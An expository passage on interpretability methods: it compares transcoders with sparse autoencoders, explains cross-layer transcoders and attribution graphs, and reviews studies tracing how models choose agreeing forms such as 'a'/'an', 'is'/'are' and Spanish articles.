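Fixed weights would be of little use if transcoders were much less accurate or harder to interpret than autoencoders. In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. They trained several transcoders and autoencoders on one layer of each model, using different values of λ. They measured accuracy by replacing the MLP's output with that of the transcoder or autoencoder and recording how well the model still predicted the next token.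 At a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as autoencoders in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size.

This result has two weaknesses. Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate by experimenting with transcoders and then used it for the autoencoders too, so the autoencoders may have performed below their best. The test was also not very demanding. In their plots, fixing the layer's output at its average changes the models' loss by only about 0.1 nats at most, so a dictionary could be quite inaccurate and still have little effect on the loss, particularly for a behaviour as specific as agreement.

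To compare interpretability, they examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, and no pattern in 1 transcoder feature and 4 autoencoder features. The difference is too small to favour either method. Of the features with a clear pattern, 16 from the autoencoder responded to a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 from the transcoder.

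Later work found a larger advantage in interpretability but a less consistent one in accuracy. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then tested whether the model could use it to tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. For features from Pythia-160M, with 32 active at a time, the model was right 78.7% of the time for transcoders and 70.2% for autoencoders. But inserting the transcoder increased Pythia's loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for the autoencoder. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% for the transcoder and 0.79% for the autoencoder. These figures contradict the 2024 finding that transcoders are at least as accurate, though the two studies used different methods to enforce sparsity.

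Paulo and colleagues solved the accuracy problem by adding a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output:

T_skip(x) = T(x) + W_skip · x

The features then only need to account for what a linear map cannot. These skip transcoders increased the loss less than autoencoders did in all four models where the researchers compared the two, and their features were still more interpretable. In Gemma-2-2B, the increase was 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the autoencoder. Paulo and colleagues did not trace circuits, but W_skip is the same on every prompt, so it should add fixed routes between features without making the existing ones vary.

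The results also extend to image-generation models. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders and autoencoders with identical architecture and training in FLUX.1 [schnell]. At the same sparsity, transcoders were about as accurate as autoencoders or slightly more accurate in six settings, covering three depths and separate streams for image and text.

None of these comparisons can show whether a dictionary has found the units the model uses, because nobody knows what those units are in ordinary models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem by building a model whose units are known. They trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once, so the MLP layer's output is a sum of 8 known vectors. They then trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer, each with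 8,192 features and 8 active at a time, and found the closest match in each to every neuron's output vector. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also 3.8 times lower.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that an autoencoder can achieve a low error with directions that are convenient for describing the output but play no part in producing it, whereas a transcoder also has to predict when each direction appears. Their model's MLP has almost the same form as a transcoder, which might give the transcoder an advantage. However, the correct vectors would also have been an ideal solution for the autoencoder, and the transcoder still did better when the researchers changed the number of active features or how they were selected. A greater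 limitation is that the model is tiny and sparse by design. The MLP layers of an ordinary language model are dense, and nobody knows whether they contain a comparable set of true features, although Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

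## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder covers one MLP layer, so tracing a whole model takes one for every layer. Models often write the same information in many layers, and each transcoder then needs its own copy of the feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give an example from the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where one path of length seven consisted entirely of features for Copenhagen. To avoid such chains, they trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a single feature can contribute to the output of many MLP layers. They used its features to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at its prediction on one prompt.

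The method is the most developed version of the transcoder approach, and later tools for tracing circuits mostly follow it. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tested it on two of the company's models: 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

### Features that write to many layers

A CLT has a set of features for each layer of the model. A feature i that belongs to layer k reads the residual stream there, x^k, and has the activation

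f_i = JumpReLU(e_i · x^k)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise turns it into zero. An ordinary transcoder feature has one decoder vector, but a CLT feature has one for its own layer and another for each later layer. If v_i^ℓ is the vector that feature i writes at layer ℓ, the CLT predicts that layer's MLP output as

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_i f_i · v_i^ℓ

where the sum includes all features from layer ℓ and earlier. Training minimises

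loss = Σ_ℓ ‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖V_i‖ · f_i)

Here y^ℓ is the true MLP output, V_i is the concatenation of feature i's decoder vectors, and the researchers choose λ and c. As in an ordinary transcoder, the first term measures error and the second enforces sparsity. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty depends mainly on how many features are active. Without the factor ‖V_i‖, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

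Ameisen and colleagues offer a reason why a model would write the same information repeatedly. In many models, including the GPT-2 and Pythia families, residual stream vectors grow much longer from layer to layer. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so anything an early layer wrote makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read. If layer 2 marks "keys" as plural, later layers may have to write that information again, more strongly, so that the layers after them can still read it. Per-layer transcoders need a "plural noun" feature in each layer that writes the information, while a CLT can use one layer-2 feature with a decoder vector for each of those layers.

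This shortens the paths in a graph. On a prompt about capital cities, paths from the prompt's tokens to the output had an average length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders, each with 10 million features in total. Short paths are easier to read and less fragile, since a single missing feature in a chain of copies stops the researcher from tracing further back. But if the original model rebuilds the information at each layer, the shorter path leaves out those steps.

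The other disadvantage is size. In a model with L layers, each feature in the first layer needs L decoder vectors, each in the second needs L − 1, and so on. With N features per layer, a CLT has N · L(L + 1)/2 decoder vectors, which grows with the square of the depth, while per-layer transcoders have N · L. For Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, a CLT with 65,536 features per layer has about 18 billion decoder parameters, compared with just over one billion parameters in the model itself.

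Even so, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, because CLTs needed fewer features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint replication by researchers from five organisations, also found that CLTs did better in GPT-2 small when both kinds had roughly the same number of parameters, but that per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

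### The local replacement model

Substituting a CLT's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model. With their largest CLT for 18L, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. They tested only words that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Errors accumulate because an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Since the replacement model disagreed with the original on half the test prompts, it cannot be relied on to explain a particular prediction.

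They therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. For "The keys to the cabinet", they build it as follows.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its residual stream, MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors.
2. Compute the CLT's features from the recorded stream and replace each MLP output y with the CLT's prediction ŷ.
3. At every layer and position, add the error term ε = y − ŷ as a constant.
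4. Hold all attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The error terms correct everything the CLT gets wrong, so the local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original model on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the CLT is good, because an untrained CLT would match just as well, with the error terms supplying nearly all of the MLP outputs.

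The last two steps make the effects of features easy to add up. Between one feature's output and another's input, the model now only adds vectors in the residual stream, multiplies them by fixed attention weights and W_OV matrices, and divides them by fixed normalisation factors, all of which are linear operations. The MLP layers would have made the effects nonlinear, but their outputs are now sums of feature contributions and constants. The only nonlinearity left is the JumpReLU inside each feature, so the input to that JumpReLU is an exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

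### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error terms, and the possible next tokens. The edge from a feature s in layer k to a feature t in layer m has the weight

edge(s → t) = f_s · Σ_ℓ (e_t · J_ℓ · v_s^ℓ), with ℓ running from k to m − 1

The matrix J_ℓ maps a vector at layer ℓ and the position of s to the resulting vector at layer m and the position of t. It sums over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads. Each head on a route multiplies the vector by its W_OV and its attention weight, while the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged apart from normalisation. Dunefsky and colleagues' formula for a connection through one head is a special case. The new formula also includes routes through several heads and adds up everything that s writes before layer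 m.

Suppose a "plural noun" feature in layer 3 has an activation of 2.0 at "keys" and writes to layers 3 and 4. A head in layer 5 attends from "cabinet" to "keys" with a weight of 0.7, and a "plural subject" feature at "cabinet" reads the result. If e_t · W_OV · v_s is 0.3 for the layer-3 vector and 0.5 for the layer-4 vector, the edge between the two features has a weight of 2.0 × 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.12, ignoring normalisation. If the attention weight were 0.2, the edge weight would be 0.32.

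*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes these edge weights as exact, unlike the gradient estimates used for autoencoder circuits. They are exact only if the attention patterns and normalisation factors keep their recorded values. The weights also depend on which CLT is used, because another would divide the same MLP outputs into different features and errors. If the subject changes from "keys" to "key", the head may attend to different words and every error term may change, so the graph for one prompt does not predict the graph for the other. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge elsewhere. The graph also does not explain the attention patterns, a gap that Kamath and colleagues address with attention tracing.

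Graphs normally include only active features, which is a problem for agreement because, as Solinsky and Pakhomov found, models mostly represent the singular by the absence of plural features. Given "The key to the cabinets", a model might therefore choose "is" partly because a "plural subject" feature stayed inactive, and the graph would have no node for that feature. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a model that declined to answer questions about unfamiliar people. They compared pairs of prompts and looked at features that were active on either one. Minimal pairs make this easy for agreement.

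### Computing and pruning the graph

To find the edges into a feature t, the software runs a backward pass through the original model, starting from t's encoder vector at the place where t reads the stream. It blocks gradients at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors, so only the linear routes remain. The pass yields a gradient vector for every earlier layer and position. The edge from a source feature is the dot product of these gradients with the source's decoder vectors, multiplied by the source's activation. One backward pass finds all the edges into one node, so the total compute is proportional to the number of active features. With about a hundred active features per token, the five tokens of "The keys to the cabinet" would require roughly 500 passes.

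By default, circuit-tracer, an open-source library by Hanna and colleagues for this method, starts from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. It can also start from the difference between two logits, which suits agreement better because a graph for "are" alone includes features that promote verbs in general, and many of these will raise the logit for "is" by about the same amount.

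The full graph may have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it. They take the absolute values of the edge weights and divide those entering each node by their total, so that each node's incoming weights sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it, and the total strength of all paths between each pair of nodes is

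B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A node's influence is its entry in B for the output, averaged over the possible next tokens and weighted by their probabilities. Ameisen and colleagues keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then do the same for edges with a limit of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On a prompt that asks for an acronym, the 80% limit left 55 nodes, while a 95% limit left 236.

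Because pruning uses absolute values, it retains the competition between the subject and the attractor. A feature that raises the score of "is" because of "cabinet" counts as much as an equally strong one that raises "are" because of "keys". But two strong routes that cancel out also stay in the graph, although their combined effect on the verb is small.

Lindsey and colleagues found that pruning works best on a dictionary that is not too sparse. They recommend training with five to ten times as many active features as the researcher wants in the final graph, then pruning the rest.

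### Grouping features into labelled nodes

A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the answer. Ameisen and colleagues grouped such features by hand into a labeled supernode, looking for features that promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a pipeline that groups features automatically, using their activations across several prompts.

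Grouping features into supernodes compensates for features that are narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them, even though each prompt had features promoting that word. Their larger CLTs had more specific features. A concept such as "plural verb" could be split across many features in the same way, so the graphs for two sentences could share few features even if the model treats both alike. A supernode hides this problem but doesn't solve it, because someone still has to decide that the features in one graph correspond to those in another.

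The greater-than task shows how much a dictionary can affect the account of a circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues found features that each covered a range of years and promoted later ones. The AI company Goodfire repeated the task with CLTs in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". According to Lindsey and colleagues, one of the features was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11. Another promoted even numbers after odd years, which has no obvious use in the task. Lindsey and colleagues attribute such narrow features to the pressure for sparsity and suggest comparing graphs for many prompts.

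### Testing a graph in the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so what it implies about the original model is a hypothesis. Researchers test these hypotheses by changing features and running the original model. This is harder with a CLT because one feature writes to several layers. In the original model, what a feature writes at layer 4 may result from what it wrote at layer 3, so adding both changes during the run could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute beforehand how the changed feature alters the MLP outputs in that range, and hold these outputs fixed. The model's own MLP layers respond to the change only after the last layer in the range.

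Hanna and colleagues used constrained patching on Gemma-2-2B with a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph contained a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and the answer, and a matching graph for Oakland contained California features. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (originally 0.441 probability) to "Sacramento" (0.303). The same method could be applied to agreement by replacing plural-subject features with singular ones and checking whether "are" becomes "is".

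Such a result supports the general role of a group of features, but it tests the individual edges only fairly weakly. The interventions change the features by much more than they normally vary, and Ameisen and colleagues usually report the range of layers with the greatest effect. They also point out that some confirmations are almost automatic. If the graph has edges from A to B and from B to C, suppressing A will nearly always weaken B when attention is frozen, because the graph and the experiment use the same fixed weights. The effects on C and on the output are the informative ones. Because attention patterns stay fixed during the test, it cannot show whether changing a noun's number would also change where the model attends.

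To check connections more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues individually ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. They compared the change in each later feature with the influence the graph predicted, and found an average rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to which features influence which others, although the comparison ignored the sign of the effects.

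### Replacement and graph completeness scores

An explanation stops at error nodes, because they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from these nodes, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes through features, rather than starting at an error node. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's immediate input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. For both scores, 1 is the best value. Graph completeness is unrelated to the completeness score used in ablation, for which 0 is the best value.

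A small invented graph shows how the scores differ. The verb's score depends on a "plural subject" feature, which depends on a "plural noun" feature, which depends on the token "keys".

| Node | Influence on the output | Share of input from tokens or features | Share of input from error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ("are" minus "is") | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "Plural subject" at "cabinet" | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
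| "Plural noun" at "keys" | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.54, since only the error-free path counts. The graph completeness score is (1.00 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.90) / (1.00 + 0.80 + 0.60) = 0.81.

If two more copies of "plural noun" were between these features, each with 10% of its input from errors, the replacement score would fall to 0.44 while graph completeness would rise slightly to 0.84. The replacement score therefore falls as chains get longer, even when each step is accurate. This may explain part of a difference that Ameisen and colleagues report for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone". With 10 million features in each case, the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT graph and 0.37 for the per-layer graph, but graph completeness was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

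On the 260 test prompts, moving from per-layer transcoders to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns. The largest CLT for 18L had about 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. For Haiku, the figures were 235 features and 21.7%, so the larger model's CLT was less sparse and less accurate.

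Ameisen and colleagues also tested the model's own neurons, and both kinds of transcoder did substantially better on measures of accuracy, sparsity and interpretability. They made the neurons sparse by setting every activation below a threshold to zero. All of the neurons together would have reproduced the MLP outputs perfectly, so the comparison shows only that strongly active neurons alone are a poor substitute for transcoder features, not that neurons in general give inaccurate circuits.

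A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a better graph. Paulo and colleagues' skip transcoders reproduce MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary transcoders, but Lindsey and colleagues found that they did not produce clearly better replacement scores in GPT-2 small. They suspect that the added linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, skip transcoders had some advantage over ordinary ones, though less than CLTs did. Lindsey and colleagues also trained a set of skip transcoders further to make the whole replacement model predict the same words as the original. Its predictions became closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

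Scores from different tools may not measure the same thing. After pruning, Lindsey and colleagues add the contributions of removed features to the error nodes, which lowers the score. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, has versions of both scores for a selected part of a graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines these versions so that only features someone has placed in a group add to the score. A low Neuronpedia score may mean only that the researcher left out many uninteresting features, such as ones that detect the start of a sentence.

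### Models that researchers can trace in 2026

Training a CLT takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use published ones. The page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 on PyPI, a public software index, lists the following sets.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | one set, from Gemma Scope | two sets, with 426,000 and 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2-1B | one set | one set, with 524,000 features |
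| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | one set for each size | none listed |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | sets for base and instruction-tuned models | none listed |
| GPT-OSS-20B | none listed | one set |

The company BluelightAI has also released CLTs for Qwen3 models, which Jakob Hansen says work with circuit-tracer. Gemma-2-2B is the easiest model to study because its graphs fit on the free GPUs in Google Colab. Hanna and colleagues also made circuit-tracer available on Neuronpedia, where anyone can generate graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B without writing code. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from the OpenMOSS group that trace attention as well as MLP features.

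The list has no transcoders for the Pythia models used in much of the earlier work on agreement, including Solinsky and Pakhomov's main experiments and Yao and colleagues' study of pythia-1b. Gemma-2-2B is the best candidate for a direct comparison, because it has both kinds of transcoder and Marks and colleagues have already built autoencoder circuits for agreement in it. Researchers could use the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 sets to compare models of different sizes, but only with per-layer transcoders from the same list. Neuronpedia hosts sparse autoencoders for some newer models, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

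Researchers can train their own CLTs for other models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 graphics processor. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released open software for the whole process and used it to train a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each layer, in 17 hours on eight H100s. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and graph completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These are higher than Ameisen and colleagues' figures for the "telephone" prompt, but the models and prompts differ.

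The same software should work for a model like pythia-1b, which has the same depth and width as Llama-3.2-1B. Draye and colleagues trained on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, which is mostly English web pages. A CLT trained on that text may lack features for kinds of agreement that English does not have, such as gender agreement between adjectives and nouns.

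## Agreement circuits traced with transcoders so far

Researchers developed transcoders and attribution graphs on tasks such as naming capital cities and completing dates. Only one published study appears to have used them to trace agreement and then tested the results by intervention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines how a model chooses between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun that determines the choice. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Subject-verb agreement differs in that the word that determines the verb's form is already in the prompt, like "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are".

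### Choosing a form before the word it agrees with

A model could write whichever article is more common and then a noun that fits it, or it could select the noun first and then write the article that fits. Hanna and Ameisen call the noun-first method latent planning and set two conditions for it. An internal representation of the later word must cause the model to write that word, and the same representation must also cause it to write suitable text beforehand, in this case the right article.

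Both conditions concern causes, because a model's activations can contain information that the model does not use. Hanna and Ameisen showed this with prompts that asked for a new animal in a children's story. A small classifier could predict fairly well from Llama-3-8B's activations at the end of the prompt which of four animals the model would mention (its F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect). But when the researchers replaced these activations with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

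They then built three sets of prompts in which a short function word has to agree with a word that comes after it.

| Task | Example prompt | Next word | Later word | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo | 411 |

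The Spanish prompt means "The sea animal with eight tentacles is", and "pulpo" means "octopus". Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the descriptions for the English and Spanish article tasks, and the researchers filtered and corrected them by hand. They also put one completed example before each of these prompts because the models otherwise tended to continue with something other than an article. A program generated the is/are prompts from subtractions with the numbers 1 to 9. "Is" is correct only when one animal remains, which happens in 8 of the 36 possible subtractions.

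The three tasks differ in how much grammar they involve. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, so "accountant" takes "an" but "young accountant" takes "a". Sentence structure does not affect the choice, and no other noun can act as an attractor. The is/are task is closer to ordinary subject–verb agreement, because the verb agrees in number with the phrase after it ("1 dog"). The Spanish article agrees with its noun's gender, which speakers have to learn word by word.

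### Performance by model size

Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. About 77% of the a/an prompts call for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would seem fairly accurate. The researchers therefore report recall for each form, which is how often the model produces that form when the prompt requires it.

All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". For "an", the two smallest models had a recall of zero because they always wrote "a". Recall rose with size among the other three, but only the 14B model exceeded 0.8. The is/are task was easier for the 8B model, which made no errors. The 4B model chose "is" on slightly under half of the prompts that required it, and the two smallest models failed. In Spanish, recall for "la" improved with size but never exceeded 0.6.

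The small models fail on "is" even though they can subtract. All the models gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb. The small models also gave the right number after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 14B model and a 32B model (tested only on its outputs) were much less accurate after the wrong verb. After "is", they tended to write "1" whatever the result of the subtraction. The larger models therefore match the verb to the upcoming number and also match the number to a verb already in the text, while the small models do neither reliably.

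The base models had slightly higher recall for "an" than the instruction-tuned models, but much lower recall for "is". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles pretraining text, whereas instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics.

### The "accountant" graph

For each prompt, Hanna and Ameisen computed an attribution graph with circuit-tracer and its per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3, which have 163,840 features in each layer. They limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features and examined some of the graphs by hand.

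The main example comes from the 14B model. The prompt is "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is", and the model continues with "an". Copying "a" from the first sentence would give the wrong answer. The graph leads from the prompt to the output through three groups of features.

1. The words of the prompt activate features for accounting. These seem to be the model's ordinary features for the concept, because they respond to it in all kinds of text and not only when the model is about to write the word.
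2. The accounting features activate others that raise the score of "accountant" itself. The researchers label this group "say 'acc'", after the beginning of the word.
3. These features in turn activate a group that raises the score of the correct article, labelled "say 'an'", and this group promotes the output "an".

Hanna and Ameisen use the term "planning features" for the features for the later word. The graph suggests that the model works out the noun first and then uses it to choose the article, as latent planning requires.

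To see how much the planning features matter, they calculated the share of the total influence from the prompt to the output that passes through them. On prompts that require "an", the share was higher when the model answered correctly. On prompts that require "a", it was lower when the model answered correctly, but the difference was smaller. The share was never large, probably because much of the influence passes through features that promote both articles. A graph for the difference between the scores of "an" and "a" would leave out most of these features.

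The number of active planning features helps explain the differences between models. On "an" prompts, the two smallest models had very few. The 4B and 8B models had many when they answered correctly and far fewer when they did not, so some of their errors probably come from failing to activate these features. The 14B model had many in both cases, which suggests its errors have another cause, such as a weak connection from the planning features to the article.

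### Switching planning features off and turning them up

Hanna and Ameisen tested the planning features by changing them in the original model. A program selected the features for each prompt. To qualify, a feature had to be active at the last word, "is". It also had to raise the score of the later noun or its beginning, or else have that noun in five of the ten texts that activated it most strongly. To change a feature's activation from z to z′, the researchers added

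(z′ − z) · v

to the output of the corresponding MLP layer, where v is the feature's decoder vector.

They set all the planning features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five on prompts it had answered incorrectly. When the correct article was "an", zeroing the features lowered its probability and multiplying them raised it considerably. The increase was slightly greater in larger models, but the method also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which probably use a similar mechanism less reliably. When the correct article was "a", neither intervention had much effect.

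This asymmetry probably arises because "a" is far more common in English, so a model will usually write it unless something pushes it towards "an". Removing the features for "biologist" therefore leaves the answer as "a", while removing those for "accountant" takes away the reason to write "an". The test also contributes to the asymmetry, because all the models had high recall for "a", which left few errors that multiplying the features could correct.

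Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar asymmetry in number, where plural features mostly work by overriding a preference for singular verbs. In the is/are task, however, the interventions affected only prompts that required the singular "is". The default in this task seems to be "are", perhaps because the prompt has already mentioned several animals. The default form therefore depends on the context as well as on the language.

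As a control, Hanna and Ameisen repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen features that were active at the last word. Zeroing these features occasionally made the models' answers worse, and multiplying them did not improve the answers. The planning features' effect is therefore not just a result of disturbing the model. The control is fairly weak, though, because most active features have little influence on the next word. A stricter comparison would insert equally strong features for a noun that takes "a" and check whether the article changes.

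### Direct and indirect effects on the article

The interventions so far do not show how the planning features affect the article. The "accountant" features might raise the score of "an" directly, if their decoder vectors point in a similar direction to the vector for "an" in the output matrix. Together with a general preference for an article, that would be enough to produce the right answer without any "say 'an'" features.

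To separate the two routes, the researchers changed the planning features again while holding the model's other features at their original values. This blocks every route through later features and leaves only the direct one. As an invented example, suppose the "accountant" feature has an activation of 2.0, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 directly to the score of "an" minus the score of "a". The feature also feeds a "say 'an'" feature with a weight of 0.6 and a constant of −0.8, and each unit of that second feature's activation adds 1.5 to the same difference.

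| Change to "accountant" | Score difference, other features free | Score difference, other features frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 0.6 |
| Multiplied by five | 8.3 | 1.1 |

Freezing the other features also made the effects much weaker in the real experiment. Zeroing the planning features did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the correct article about as often as it raised it. Most of the effect must therefore pass through later MLP layers. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the "say 'an'" features carry it, which agrees with the graph. But the experiment froze all the other features at once, so it cannot show that the "say 'an'" features are responsible. Freezing or removing only those features would be a more direct test.

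Another experiment counts against a strong direct route. The researchers activated planning features from the article task while the models continued unrelated children's stories. The models often then wrote the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the noun's features promoted the article by themselves, the article should have appeared more often.

Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, just as it writes a long word in several pieces, without choosing the article separately. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same kind of mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase. This is a reasonable answer for the is/are task, but it does not rule out stored phrases in the article task.

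### Numbers, Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

In the is/are graphs, features for the number 1 activate features that promote "is". Both interventions worked on prompts that required "is", and the direct route had a somewhat larger effect than in the article task. The comparison with "are" is less clear, partly because the models made no errors on "are" prompts. Features for 1 were also the most common number features, followed by those for 2 and 3. The models may represent small numbers differently, or the transcoders may have missed the features for larger ones. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell which, and the same uncertainty applies whenever a graph lacks an expected feature.

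The method did worst on Spanish. The planning features the researchers found often responded to the English word for the object, although English nouns have no grammatical gender. In the octopus example, a feature for "octopus" could identify the object about to be named but not the Spanish noun's gender, so something else in the model has to combine the concept with the language. Hanna and colleagues found a similar separation in Gemma-2-2B with a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, where features for basketball and features for Spanish text formed different routes to the answer.

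Changing the planning features had little effect on "el" and "la", even when both Spanish and English features were included. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mainly to how few of these features were active on these prompts, and suggest that Qwen-3 is weaker in Spanish than in English and Chinese. The models' low recall for "la" supports that explanation. The models may still compute gender in ways these transcoders do not capture, so the result is weak evidence of how a model that is good at Spanish would handle gender.

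Because Qwen-3 is good at Chinese, the researchers also tested measure words, which Chinese requires between a number and a noun. They work like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". The noun determines which one to use, so birds take *zhī* and paintings take *fú*. Each of the ten test sentences stops just before a different measure word. The graphs contained features for the expected nouns, including "bird" and "painting", and features that promote measure words in general. Features specific to a single measure word were less common. The measure word for cattle had them, but some others did not.

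The intervention here was stricter than in the English tasks. For every pairing of the ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the planning features of one sentence, inserted those of the other, and checked whether the measure word changed to match the inserted noun. They counted a measure word as correct if the model itself had produced it for that noun in the other sentence. The success rate rose with model size, from 20% to 52.2%. Freezing the later parts of the model made the effects about half as large.

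The difference between these results shows that the later MLP layers help select the measure word, even though the graphs often have no feature for that step, so the transcoders must be missing part of the mechanism. The direct route is stronger than in English, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. The percentages are rough, since they come from only ten sentences, chosen because the larger models were known to complete them as expected.

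### The difference from agreement with an earlier subject

None of these experiments traces how the model gets from "keys" to "are". In the "accountant" example, the planning features are active at the last word of the prompt, where the model also chooses the article. They connect to the "say 'an'" features within that one position, so the connection does not depend on an attention pattern. When the subject comes earlier, attention has to carry the grammatical number of the right noun to the position where the model predicts the verb. Transcoder graphs explain this part of agreement least well, and the article task does not involve it.

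Hanna and Ameisen's experiments on rhyme are closer in this respect, although rhyme is not a grammatical dependency. When a model completes a couplet, the last word of the first line restricts the last word of the second. The graphs for the larger Qwen-3 models show features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line. Attention carries this information into the second line, where similar features promote a word with the same sound.

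Because the graphs hold attention patterns fixed, the researchers needed separate experiments to find out why the model attends to the end of the first line. They suspected that features that become active shortly before a line ends were responsible. When they multiplied these features by −5, every model except the smallest rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets it had previously rhymed correctly. They then identified the five attention heads most affected by strongly suppressing the same features. Redirecting those heads' attention away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, though less than suppressing the features did, which suggests that the features work partly by directing these heads.

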